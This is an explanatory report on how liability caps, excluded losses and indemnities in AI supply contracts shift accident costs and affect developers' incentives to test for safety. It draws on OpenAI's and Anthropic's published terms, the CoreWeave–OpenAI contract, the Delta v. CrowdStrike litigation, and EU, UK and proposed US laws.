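# Liability caps and indemnities in AI supply contracts, and their effect on safety

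## What are liability caps and indemnities, and how could they affect safety?

A liability cap is a contract clause or statute that limits how much one party must pay when something goes wrong. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses or legal costs from a stated kind of claim. Businesses use both in contracts for software, cloud computing and outsourcing. They also use them in AI supply contracts, in which a developer (a company that trains an AI model and sells access to it) supplies a deployer (a business that uses the model in its own product or operations).

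These clauses can affect safety because a developer that expects to pay the whole cost of an accident has a financial reason to prevent it, for example by testing its model. Limiting the payment weakens that reason. How much it weakens depends on who bears the rest of the loss, what they knew about the risk, and what other reasons the developer has to be careful. The effect matters most for tail risks, which are very unlikely events with very large losses, because the harm can far exceed the limit.

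### Four kinds of clause

Common Paper's *Cloud Service Agreement* is a free standard contract, written by a committee of attorneys, for selling online software. It contains all the basic terms, and the model clauses below simplify its wording.

A cap might read, "Neither side will pay the other more than the last 12 months of fees." Common Paper's template leaves the parties to fill in the multiple of annual fees. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Liability 101*, which covers English-law technology contracts in general, reports that cloud providers rarely accept caps above 12 months' fees, and that limits for data breaches range from 100% to 500% of fees. The law firm warns that if the cap is too low, a supplier may find it easier to walk away from the contract than to perform it.

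Excluded losses are kinds of loss that one side cannot recover from the other at all. For example, a contract might say, "Neither side will pay for the other's lost profits or indirect losses." These losses are removed from a claim before the cap is applied.

A carve-out is a type of claim that the cap doesn't cover, as in "The cap does not limit a party's duty to indemnify." Common Paper's default terms leave indemnities unlimited and set a separate, higher cap for privacy and security breaches. Lawyers also negotiate carve-outs for gross negligence, carelessness so serious that many courts refuse to let a contract excuse it.

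An indemnity might read: "The seller will pay the buyer's damages and legal costs if an outsider claims that the service infringes a copyright." Buyers can also indemnify sellers, and those indemnities matter a good deal for accidents.

In a hypothetical contract, a retailer pays $2 million a year for an AI service, and the seller's liability is capped at one year's fees. A fault in the service costs the retailer $3 million in repairs and $6 million in lost profit. The contract excludes lost profit, so the retailer can claim only $3 million, and the cap reduces that to $2 million. The retailer bears the other $7 million. An artist then wins $5 million from the retailer because the service reproduced a copyrighted picture. The seller's indemnity covers that claim, and a carve-out exempts it from the cap, so the seller pays all $5 million.

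AI suppliers usually sell "as is" and give only narrow indemnities, according to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026).

### Who has a contract with whom

An AI model reaches the public through a chain of companies. Firms such as Nvidia and TSMC design or make chips, and cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure rent out computing power. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that power to train models, and deployers build the models into products for users. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations in this network, a count that misses private deals. It describes the network as more a web than a line, because one company can fill several roles. OpenAI, for example, is both a developer and a deployer because it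 trains models and runs a public chatbot.

In the AI supply chain, each party mostly contracts with the next one. The chip supplier has a contract with the cloud company, the cloud company with the developer, the developer with the deployer, and the deployer with its users. For example, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* allow business customers to use its services to power products for their own customers and end users.

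Companies often buy AI from a software vendor that built its product on another company's model. The buyer then has a contract with the vendor but not with the model's developer. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues, 2026) provides template clauses for companies buying AI from a vendor, and the clauses cover this arrangement. Cloud and model providers appear in the buyer's contract only as the vendor's subcontractors for handling data.

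A third party is someone harmed who signed no contract with the developer or the deployer. Suppose a chemical plant uses an AI model to control its valves, the model makes an error, and a leak injures people living nearby. The plant's operator is the deployer and the neighbours are third parties, so no cap in the operator's contract with the developer binds them. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, make third-party harm the main exception to their view that AI companies should be free to divide up liability by contract. Unlike developers, intermediaries and users, the neighbours had no chance to bargain over who pays.

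The neighbours can try to sue the operator, the developer or both, but what the developer finally bears still depends on the contract. If the neighbours win against the operator, the operator may try to recover the money from the developer, but the cap limits how much it can get. If they win against the developer, the developer pays them and may seek an indemnity from the operator. Common Paper's standard terms bar customers from using the product where a failure could reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or environmental damage. A customer that breaks this rule must indemnify the seller against outsiders' claims that result, and by default the cap does not apply. Under these terms, the plant's operator would have to reimburse the developer in full, though the developer would recover only what the operator could pay.

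Even the draft by Bridge and colleagues, which starts from the buyer's side, has the buyer indemnify the seller against claims from downstream use of the model's output, except where the seller's own breach caused the loss. They note that gross negligence or fraud by the seller is another common exception.

Governments can limit liability more directly than contracts can, because a statute also binds people who signed nothing. A liability shield is a law that stops or restricts lawsuits, usually if the company meets stated conditions. A backstop is a government promise to pay losses above what companies and insurers cover. Such schemes normally leave the company responsible for the first part of the loss, called the retention, which it must pay itself or insure.

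### Negligence, strict liability and the accident model

A third party's claim depends on the rule of liability. Under negligence, a company pays only if it was careless. A court decides this by comparing the company's precautions with a standard of "due care". Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Negligence is the dominant rule, according to the economist Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008), and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. *Tort* law, which covers such claims between people with no contract, almost certainly already applies to leading AI developers for at least some harms, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Courts or legislatures have yet to settle the details.

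Economists study these rules with a simple model. A company chooses an amount x to spend on safety. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident happens, the company pays for a harm of L. Its expected cost, meaning its average cost once the odds are taken into account, is

x + p(x)L

and it picks the x that makes this sum smallest. If L is the whole harm, the sum is also the total cost to society, so the company's best choice is society's best choice. It keeps spending as long as the next dollar of safety removes more than a dollar of expected harm, and then it stops. Shavell credits the first proof to a 1973 article by J. P. Brown. Negligence gives the same level of care if courts set due care at the right level, because the company spends just enough to escape liability.

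*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that the two rules have different effects on how much business a company does. Some accidents happen even when a company is careful. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for these accidents, so its price doesn't include their cost and customers buy too much. In Shavell's example, careful taxi drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they still hit, so fares are too low and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares include the cost of the accidents.

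According to the same article, sellers take no care when the victims are strangers and nobody can make the sellers pay. When the victims are customers who know how risky each seller is, sellers take the right amount of care even without a liability rule, because buyers avoid the dangerous ones. The neighbours of the chemical plant are strangers, and a deployer is a customer who may or may not know the risk.

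If a company's liability is limited to C, an amount smaller than the harm L, the company minimises x + p(x)C. The harm has not changed, but each dollar spent on safety now saves the company less, so it spends less on safety.

### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer is about to release a model that could cause one accident, which would do $20 billion of harm to third parties. Strict liability applies. The developer can spend nothing, $20 million, $60 million or $120 million on testing, and more testing makes the accident less likely. The last two columns of the table add the cost of testing to the developer's expected payment under a liability limit of $5 billion or $1 billion. With $20 million of testing and a $5 billion limit, for example, the total is $20 million plus a 0.5% chance of paying $5 billion, or $45 million. Bold type marks the lowest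 total in each column.

| Spending on testing | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, paying at most $5bn | Developer's cost, paying at most $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $200m | $200m | $50m | **$10m** |
| $20m | 0.5% | $100m | $120m | **$45m** | $25m |
| $60m | 0.25% | $50m | **$110m** | $72.5m | $62.5m |
| $120m | 0.2% | $40m | $160m | $130m | $122m |

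Spending $60 million is best for society, and a developer that had to pay for the whole harm would choose it. Raising spending from $20 million to $60 million costs $40 million and removes $50 million of expected harm. Raising it to $120 million costs another $60 million and removes only $10 million of expected harm, so even a developer with unlimited liability should not choose the safest option.

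A developer that pays at most $5 billion spends $20 million on testing. Raising that to $60 million would cost it another $40 million but save it only $12.5 million in expected payments. A developer that pays at most $1 billion spends nothing on testing, since the first $20 million would save it just $5 million.

Third parties bear the losses. The $1 billion limit cuts the developer's expected cost from $110 million to $10 million, but third parties, whom the developer would have compensated in full, now bear an expected $190 million. Society is therefore $90 million worse off. Under the $5 billion limit, the net loss to society falls to $10 million, although third parties still bear $75 million.

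Safety spending falls in steps as the limit comes down. With these numbers, the developer chooses $60 million of testing at any limit above $16 billion, $20 million at any limit between $4 billion and $16 billion, and nothing below $4 billion. Raising the limit from $1 billion to $3 billion would therefore get victims more money but no extra testing. The steps arise because the developer has only four options. If it could spend any amount, each cut in the limit would usually reduce testing spending a little.

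Switching to negligence does not improve the result under either limit. Suppose courts set due care at $60 million of testing, so a developer that spends that much owes nothing after an accident. Under the $5 billion limit, the developer still saves money by spending only $20 million and risking a judgment, for an expected total cost of $45 million. Under the $1 billion limit, its cheapest option is still to spend nothing on testing.

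A developer could fall in one of the last two columns because a statute sets the limit, because it is judgment-proof (unable to pay the full damages it could owe), or because victims fail to prove what harmed them. If victims succeed one time in four, the developer expects to pay $5 billion per accident and decides how much to test based on that amount.

Insurance can have the same effect. If an insurer pays everything above a $1 billion retention and charges the same premium however much the developer tests, the developer spends nothing on testing. Taking less care because someone else will pay for the loss is called moral hazard. An insurer restores the incentive to test if it can observe the testing and set the premium accordingly.

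A cap in a supply contract does not by itself limit what the developer owes third parties, since they never agreed to it. A deployer could, for example, limit the developer's losses by promising to reimburse it for everything above $5 billion. If liability could reach $20 billion, the deployer would then bear up to $15 billion of the risk and have its own reason to insist on testing. Whether it does so depends on whether it understands the risk and could pay.

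### Motives the example leaves out

The example counts only testing costs and damages. Real companies also care about their reputation, since an accident can drive customers and investors away. They face regulators too, and in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst expects failures by AI agents to affect investors through tighter regulation as well as legal liability. Companies' staff also have their own values. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that a researcher quit Anthropic in September 2026, warning that frontier labs are "gambling with our lives".

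Some of these motives would fit into the model, though the staff's values are the hardest to put a figure on. If an accident also cost the developer $4 billion in lost business, a developer with a $1 billion limit would behave like one with a $5 billion limit and spend $20 million. The model also assumes that the developer knows the odds in the second column, which nobody knows for a new AI model. A regulation requiring $60 million of testing, by contrast, applies whatever the developer expects to pay after an accident. Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, since injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay in full.

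## What do AI contracts say about who pays?

Published AI contracts set far lower limits than the billions of dollars in the invented example, because they tie the cap to what the customer pays. OpenAI and Anthropic each limit what they owe a business customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months. The indemnities in the same contracts have no limit, whether the supplier or the customer gives them.

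### The published terms of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI uses a single services agreement to sell business versions of ChatGPT and access to its API, the connection through which other companies' software uses its models. The table gives the version that took effect on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes identical exceptions from the newer version, and its *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary of that version, gives the same twelve-month cap. Anthropic's commercial terms took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*.

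| | OpenAI services agreement | Anthropic commercial terms |
|---|---|---|
| Date of text | In force from 31 May 2025; successor in force from 1 January 2026 | In force from 17 June 2025 |
| Cap, for both sides | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Excluded losses | Indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits | The same, with revenue, production, goodwill, data and the cost of a substitute service also on the list |
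| Warranty of performance | The service will match its documentation in all material respects; otherwise "as is" | None; "as is" |
| Outside the cap | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, the customer's fees | Indemnities |
| Developer indemnifies customer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer indemnifies developer for | Claims related to the customer's applications, its inputs and outputs, or use that breaches the agreement | Claims related to the customer's inputs and data, or to use that breaks Anthropic's usage rules |

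Suppose a parcel company has paid Anthropic $40,000 over the past year, and an agent built on Anthropic's model scrambles its delivery schedule. The company loses $300,000 of revenue and spends $60,000 on staff to repair the schedule. The contract excludes lost revenue. The company might recover the repair cost, but only up to $40,000. If it had signed up only a month before the accident and paid $3,000, it could recover no more than $3,000. The cap depends on the fees paid, and those depend on how heavily the customer uses the model, which has little to do with how much damage a mistake could do.

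The cap matters only if the developer is liable, and the rest of the contract makes liability hard to show. Anthropic gives no warranty that its model works. OpenAI promises that its service will match the documentation but disclaims any guarantee that the output will be accurate, so a wrong answer is not by itself a breach. Both companies make the customer responsible for checking the output. Anthropic's customers must also warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also make users responsible for the actions an agent takes for them, including purchases, and for supervising it as closely as the task warrants.

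The exceptions differ more than the caps do. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic makes no such exception and applies its cap to negligence and strict product liability as far as the law allows, though courts may refuse to enforce this in the worst cases. For data breaches, OpenAI lets customers claim indirect losses such as lost profits if it failed to follow its own security measures, but the total still cannot exceed a year's fees.

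OpenAI's liability cap varies by contract. Its separate *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* limits OpenAI's total liability to $1,000 and requires merchants to indemnify OpenAI.

### Who covers an accident

Both contracts cap the customer's liability as well as the developer's, so on paper the two get the same protection. The indemnities undo much of that, because neither company caps them and only the customer's can cover physical accidents.

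If the operator of the chemical plant whose valves an AI model controls had built its controller on OpenAI's API, the controller would be a "customer application". If the neighbours then sued OpenAI over a leak, the operator would have to pay OpenAI's damages and legal costs, without limit. The clause contains no exception for a fault in OpenAI's own model. If the neighbours sued the operator instead, it would have no matching indemnity from OpenAI, and it could recover at most a year's fees unless OpenAI was grossly negligent. The operator would therefore bear nearly the whole loss whichever company the neighbours sued, provided it could pay.

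Anthropic asks for less. Its customers must cover claims that relate to their inputs and data, or to use that breaks its usage policy and other restrictions. An operator that followed all the rules could argue that it owes nothing for the leak. Anthropic could answer that the claim relates to inputs, since the model acted on readings from the plant's sensors. That interpretation would extend the indemnity to almost any accident, because every output follows from some input. A narrower one would limit it to complaints about the inputs themselves, such as private data that the customer had no right to use. Anthropic loses this indemnity to the extent that a claim arises from its own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of the agreement or violation of law, but these exceptions don't include ordinary carelessness.

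OpenAI's contract for US federal agencies, offered through the reseller Carahsoft, doesn't require the customer to indemnify OpenAI. It also lifts the liability cap for fraud and for death or personal injury caused by OpenAI's negligence. Procurement rules limit what an agency may sign, so these changes probably result more from law than from bargaining. Still, they show that OpenAI can sell its services without the indemnity or a cap on those claims.

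### How the copyright indemnities work

Copyright is the main risk that developers have agreed to take back from their customers. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, Google, Adobe, Shutterstock, IBM and OpenAI had promised customers some protection against intellectual property claims over AI output, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, and Anthropic then did the same. Every provider attached exceptions, and most excluded users of free versions. Developers may have accepted this risk and left others with the buyer because customers can't inspect a model's training data.

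Suppose a publisher prints a book cover that an AI model generated, and an illustrator sues the publisher for copying. The indemnity then works in stages.

1. The publisher promptly tells the developer about the claim and cooperates with the defence. Anthropic can refuse to pay if a late notice seriously damages the defence.
2. The developer takes over the case and chooses the lawyers. Anthropic's customers can reject a settlement that would make them admit wrongdoing or accept a continuing obligation. OpenAI needs the customer's consent to settle unless the deal costs the customer nothing and requires no admission.
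3. The developer pays the judgment or the agreed settlement. The twelve-month cap does not apply, so a publisher that spent $500 on the model could have a $5 million judgment paid for it.

Neither company's promise extends to the publisher's own losses, such as the cost of pulping the book.

Anthropic's indemnity covers claims about the customer's paid use of the service, the data Anthropic trained the model on, and the output. OpenAI splits its indemnity between two documents. Its services agreement covers claims that the service itself infringes someone's rights, but excludes claims arising from "customer content", which OpenAI defines as both inputs and outputs. The protection for outputs is in the separate service terms. The services agreement incorporates that protection, exempts it from any cap, and bars OpenAI from materially reducing it without the customer's written agreement.

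OpenAI updated the service terms on 13 November 2026. They withdraw the protection for outputs in six situations:

- The customer or its users knew, or should have known, that the output was infringing or likely to infringe.
- They disabled, ignored or didn't use relevant citation, filtering or safety features that OpenAI provides.
- Someone modified the output, or used it in combination with another company's products or services.
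- The customer had no right to use the input or the files it used to adapt the model.
- The claim is about a trademark, and arises from using the output in trade.
- The output is from a third party's content.

The condition on modified output is hard for an ordinary business to meet. A designer who crops the picture and sets a title over it has modified it, and OpenAI could then refuse the whole claim. Anthropic's similar exception applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the change, so Anthropic would still pay for copying that was already in the picture. Anthropic adds an exception of its own for customers who carry out a patented invention that appears in an output.

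The condition on safety features gives customers a financial reason to leave them on, at least where the danger is copying. That incentive is weaker for other harms. The services agreement forbids customers to bypass OpenAI's safety measures, and a customer that does so must cover the resulting claims. But a customer with its own application must already cover any claim related to that application. In the chemical plant case, the operator would owe OpenAI the same indemnity whether it had kept the filters on or turned them off, although OpenAI could cut off its access for breaking the rules.

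Customers get the least protection for new products. OpenAI accepts no liability for test versions of its services and excludes them from its indemnities. The indemnities also exclude Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions, under a change that ConductAtlas dates to 17 October 2026.

### How typical these terms are

*Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article by Mack on Stanford Law School's website, compares AI vendors' contracts with ordinary contracts for online software. It covers a wider group of sellers, using data from TermScout, a company that rates how fair technology contracts are.

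| Share of contracts in which the vendor | AI vendors | Ordinary online software |
|---|---|---|
| caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| commits to complying with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| indemnifies the customer for intellectual property claims | 33% | not given |
| claims rights to use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

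The two 17% figures measure different promises. Both, like the rest of the table, come from TermScout's own database of anonymised data on thousands of IT services agreements. The AI side of the comparison was "a sampling of contracts from various AI vendors". Mack doesn't give the sample's size, the contracts' dates or the vendors' names, so readers can't tell whether the vendors were mostly developers or mostly smaller firms that build on developers' models.

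The number of AI contracts in the sample is missing. If there were fifty, the gap between 88% and 81% would be three or four contracts, which could easily be chance. Mack also writes that AI vendors often set their caps below industry norms, but these percentages don't measure how large the caps are. Caps are common in both groups, and on this evidence an AI buyer is only slightly more likely to have a capped contract.

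The gap in warranties is much wider, at 25 percentage points for the promise that the product matches its documentation. A gap that size would be harder to attribute to chance, even in a modest sample. A missing warranty can also hurt a buyer more than a low cap does. A buyer with a warranty can recover something, up to the cap, when the product fails to do what the seller described, but a buyer without one must show that the seller broke some other duty to recover anything.

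On three of these measures, OpenAI, Anthropic or both are more generous than the typical vendor in the sample. OpenAI and Anthropic indemnify customers for intellectual property claims, which only a third of the AI vendors in the sample did. OpenAI warrants its documentation, and Anthropic agrees to comply with the laws that apply to providing its services. But these promises may not protect the final buyer. Anthropic's copyright indemnity covers its customer and that customer's personnel, successors and assigns. If the customer is a small vendor that sells a transcription tool to a hospital, the indemnity doesn't cover the hospital. Unless the vendor gives its own indemnity, the hospital would have to pay for a copyright claim against it, even though Anthropic might have protected the vendor against the same claim.

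ConductAtlas classifies clauses as exceptions to liability caps at 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks. The category is too loose to show how often companies accept unlimited liability, because its examples include a clause in which the telehealth company Teladoc simply refuses liability, the opposite of an exception to a cap.

### Anthropic's prospectus and OpenAI's cloud contract

Standard terms bind the customers who accept them unchanged. Large customers can negotiate different terms, which rarely become public. The main exceptions come from companies that sell shares to the public, which must tell investors about their risks and publish their most important contracts.

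Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026, discloses "uncapped indemnities", as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic's published terms contain one, the copyright promise, and the company may have given others to individual customers. Sellers also reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. No customer's indemnity was involved, because authors had sued Anthropic itself, but the sum gives an idea of what a promise to cover claims over training data could cost if copyright owners sued customers instead.

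Anthropic's prospectus also warns investors that AI agents could expose the company to large and unpredictable claims if they cause harm while acting for users, and that its contractual protections are uncertain in such cases, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Anthropic's published terms leave most of the cost of an agent's mistake with the customer, so the company is admitting that this arrangement might not hold. One reason is that the people an agent harms may never have agreed to the terms.

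Customers have one remedy that the cap doesn't limit. They can end Anthropic's standard contract at any time by giving notice, while Anthropic must give them 30 days' notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts this freedom with the billions of dollars that Anthropic has committed to cloud suppliers. A serious accident could therefore cost Anthropic far more in lost customers than in capped damages, and it would still owe the suppliers. The simple accident model leaves out this loss of business, which fixed commitments make worse.

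CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI gives a fuller view of a negotiated deal. CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, published the contract as an exhibit to a filing with the US securities regulator. OpenAI, the customer, obtained broader promises than it makes to its own customers in its standard terms. Both companies warrant that their services will perform according to their documentation, but CoreWeave also warrants that it will comply with all applicable laws. It also indemnifies OpenAI against outsiders' claims over CoreWeave's negligence, including claims for death, bodily injury and property damage.

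The promise on injuries is less risky for CoreWeave than it would be for OpenAI, since renting out computers seldom hurts anyone. Most of CoreWeave's indemnities are also capped, but its liability is unlimited for infringement claims, breaches of confidentiality, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Security breaches have a separate cap. The contract counts certain costs of a data leak, such as government fines and a year of credit monitoring for the people affected, as direct damages, so CoreWeave can't reject them as excluded losses.

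CoreWeave blacked out both cap amounts and the list of claims for which OpenAI must indemnify it, but the liability clause reveals several of those claims. OpenAI must cover, without limit, claims over infringement, breaches of confidentiality, and use of the service that is unlawful or breaks CoreWeave's acceptable use policy. It must also cover claims that result from its own security failures, up to the separate cap for security breaches. So OpenAI, as a buyer, accepted much the same duty that it and Anthropic impose on their own customers, which is to protect the supplier from the consequences of misuse.

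### Why most negotiated terms stay private

The contract between CoreWeave and OpenAI makes its terms, and even its existence, the confidential information of both parties. CoreWeave could not file it with the securities regulator without OpenAI's consent, which OpenAI could refuse only on reasonable grounds. CoreWeave could then leave out details that it normally kept private and judged immaterial to investors. An unlisted developer that sells to an unlisted deployer does not have to make such a filing.

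Published terms are only a starting point for large customers. In OpenAI's federal version, the order form overrides the standard agreement wherever the two conflict, so a customer could negotiate a higher cap in the order form without any change to the public text. Anthropic's terms allow amendments that both sides sign. Even government purchases are partly hidden, because a federal agency must give OpenAI a chance to object before releasing the company's confidential information under a freedom of information request.

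Disputes rarely make the terms public either. Both companies' standard contracts send disagreements to private arbitration if the parties can't settle them informally, and Anthropic's also rules out class actions. A customer whose losses exceeded the cap after an accident would contest it in arbitration, and other customers might never learn what happened.

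## Will courts enforce the caps?

Courts in the United States and England usually enforce a liability cap that two businesses agreed to. They reason that the customer could have bargained for a higher limit, bought insurance or gone to another supplier. If the cap equals twelve months of fees, a customer that loses millions of dollars can therefore recover no more than those fees unless its case fits an exception.

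### The exceptions

In New York, Georgia and many other US states, a cap does not protect a company that was grossly negligent. New York's highest court applied this rule in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), after an alarm company failed to report a fire in a Manhattan skyscraper. The court described gross negligence as conduct that "smacks of intentional wrongdoing" and left a jury to decide whether the company's conduct met that standard. It applied the rule both to clauses that exclude liability and to clauses that limit damages to a nominal sum. If an AI contract caps damages at the customer's annual fees, a customer that pays a few thousand dollars a year could argue that its cap is nominal too.

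The liability cap in OpenAI's published contract doesn't apply to gross negligence, so a customer would only have to prove gross negligence to avoid the cap. An Anthropic customer would also have to persuade an arbitrator that the law overrides the cap in the contract.

Companies can't cap their liability for deliberate harm either. California's Civil Code forbids a company to exempt itself from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury to others. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's Supreme Court ruled that this also prevents a company from limiting the damages, but it left caps in force for ordinary breaches of contract. New York's highest court drew a similar line in *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), where a software supplier had abandoned a project for financial reasons. It held that this was not a "willful act" under the contract's exception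 to the cap, because the supplier had not set out to harm the customer. The wilful misconduct exception may therefore do little to stop a supplier from walking away because its cap is low, which is the danger Norton Rose Fulbright described.

A court can refuse to enforce the cap if the supplier won the contract by fraud, for example by inventing safety test results. Courts also refuse to enforce *unconscionable* terms, meaning extremely one-sided terms that the stronger party obtained unfairly, but businesses seldom win on this ground. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model sales law that nearly every US state has adopted, a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable, but a limit on damages for commercial losses is not.

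The neighbours of the chemical plant didn't sign the contract, so they need no exception to the cap, but they still have to find a legal claim that covers their loss. That is harder when they have lost only money, because courts rarely award people outside a contract damages for purely financial losses.

### Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to its Falcon security software, which crashed more than eight million Windows computers (Fortune, 2024). Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights, delaying about 1.3 million passengers, and had to reset 40,000 servers by hand (Transportation Today, *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, 2025). Delta said the outage cost it $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, less $50 million saved on fuel (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer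 outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025).

The companies' June 2022 contract limited CrowdStrike's liability and excluded consequential losses, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike's lawyer said the company should owe less than $10 million, under 2% of Delta's figure. CrowdStrike also blamed Delta's ageing computer systems, since American and United recovered within three days and Delta took five.

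CrowdStrike and Delta sued each other on 25 October 2024. CrowdStrike asked a federal court to rule that it owed only what the contract allowed, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Delta sued in a Georgia state court for breach of contract, gross negligence, fraud, computer trespass and several other wrongs. Some of these claims could take the case outside the cap if Delta proves them.

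CrowdStrike asked the Georgia court to dismiss the suit, relying mainly on the contract's cap and Georgia's *economic loss rule*, NBC Philadelphia reported. The rule generally requires a company that has lost only money through a failed contract to sue for breach of contract. It supports the cap because it stops a customer from avoiding the contract's limits by calling a breach a tort.

Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe granted part of CrowdStrike's request on 16 May 2025 and refused the rest. She let the gross negligence claim continue because Delta had alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. CrowdStrike's president had also said publicly that the company did something "horribly wrong". AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes her as saying that she was applying "indulgent standards". Under Georgia's rules a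 judge can dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain to fail, so her decision is weak evidence that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

The computer trespass claim also survived. Delta says it had chosen not to receive automatic updates, and the judge found that Delta had adequately alleged that CrowdStrike knowingly entered its computers without permission.

Delta had less success with its other claims. It had already withdrawn those for product liability and unfair business practices, and the judge rejected fraud claims about anything CrowdStrike said before the companies signed their contract. Transportation Today reports that she dismissed the fraud claim completely, but CRN quotes the order describing the fraud allegation as "more limited than the claim Delta has alleged", so a narrower version may remain.

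Reuters reported that Delta could pursue "much of its lawsuit", while Transportation Today's headline said the judge had dismantled most of it. Both descriptions are defensible, because the ruling left Delta with fewer claims but kept the one most likely to defeat the cap. Transportation Today also reads the ruling as a sign that the cap will hold, but the passages it quotes are about the economic loss rule and don't settle whether the cap applies if Delta proves gross negligence. In those passages, the judge does show some reluctance to relieve large companies of terms they agreed to, calling both sides "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have agreed to avoid the economic loss rule.

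The parties were still exchanging evidence in early June 2026, according to CrowdStrike's quarterly report. The company told investors it could not estimate what it might lose.

Airline passengers also sued CrowdStrike, and the cap did not apply to them because they had no contract with the company. A federal court in Texas dismissed their claims in June 2025, according to CrowdStrike (2025). It ruled that the Airline Deregulation Act, which stops states from regulating airline services, barred the claims even though CrowdStrike isn't an airline. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026.

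### Laws that override the caps

EU and UK legislation makes some liability caps invalid. Two US Senate proposals would do the same for AI in particular: the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), introduced by Senators Durbin and Hawley, and a 2026 draft by Senator Blackburn, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act*.

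| Law or proposal | Whom it protects | Clauses it voids |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | People whom a defective product harms | Any term that limits or excludes their claim |
| EU Data Act | Businesses that had to accept a term they tried to negotiate | Unfair terms on access to data, use of data, and liability for breaking data duties |
| UK Unfair Contract Terms Act | Businesses (a separate law covers consumers) | Any limit on liability for death or injury through negligence; unreasonable limits on other negligence, or on breach of the seller's standard terms |
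| AI LEAD Act and Blackburn draft | Deployers and users of AI | Waivers of rights, bans on a forum or procedure, and unreasonable limits on liability |

The new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, though an injured person must still show that the product was defective. If a defective model injured a neighbour of the chemical plant, the developer could not rely on a contract term to limit or exclude its liability to that neighbour. The 1985 directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for injuries from identical defective items, at no less than €70 million. The new directive replaces it and removes that option.

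The directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for work. The parcel company whose delivery schedule an AI agent scrambled would get nothing. If a deployer compensates an injured person and then tries to recover the money from the developer, national law and their contract determine how much the deployer gets, so the developer's cap could still leave the deployer with most of the cost.

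The EU Data Act has applied since September 2025, and its rule on unfair terms protects companies of any size. If a customer challenges a term, the seller must prove that it did not impose it. A clause that excludes or limits liability for gross negligence or intentional acts is always unfair, and one that "inappropriately" limits liability for a breach is presumed unfair. But the rule covers only terms about data. It could help a customer if a developer leaked its confidential files, but an operator whose valves opened because of a model's mistake would struggle to show that the rule applies.

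The UK Act has the widest effect on ordinary commercial caps, because a court can review any cap in a seller's standard terms. The seller must show that the cap was reasonable when the parties signed. If the cap is a fixed sum, the court considers the seller's resources and whether it could have insured itself. In *St Albans v. International Computers* (1996), a software error led an English council to set a local tax too low. The supplier had capped its liability at £100,000. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance, and awarded £1.3 million. The Court of Appeal reduced the award but agreed about the cap.

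An AI developer with large resources that caps its liability at one small customer's fees might face the same objection. It could answer that it sells cheaply to millions of customers and can't insure each of them against every loss. A UK customer whose contract is governed by California law generally can't use the Act unless the seller chose that law mainly to evade it.

### The Senate proposals

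Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer's contract with a deployer could not include language that waives a right, "proscribes any forum or procedure" or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm from the product. The same ban would apply to the terms that developers and deployers set for users, and any language that violated it would be unenforceable.

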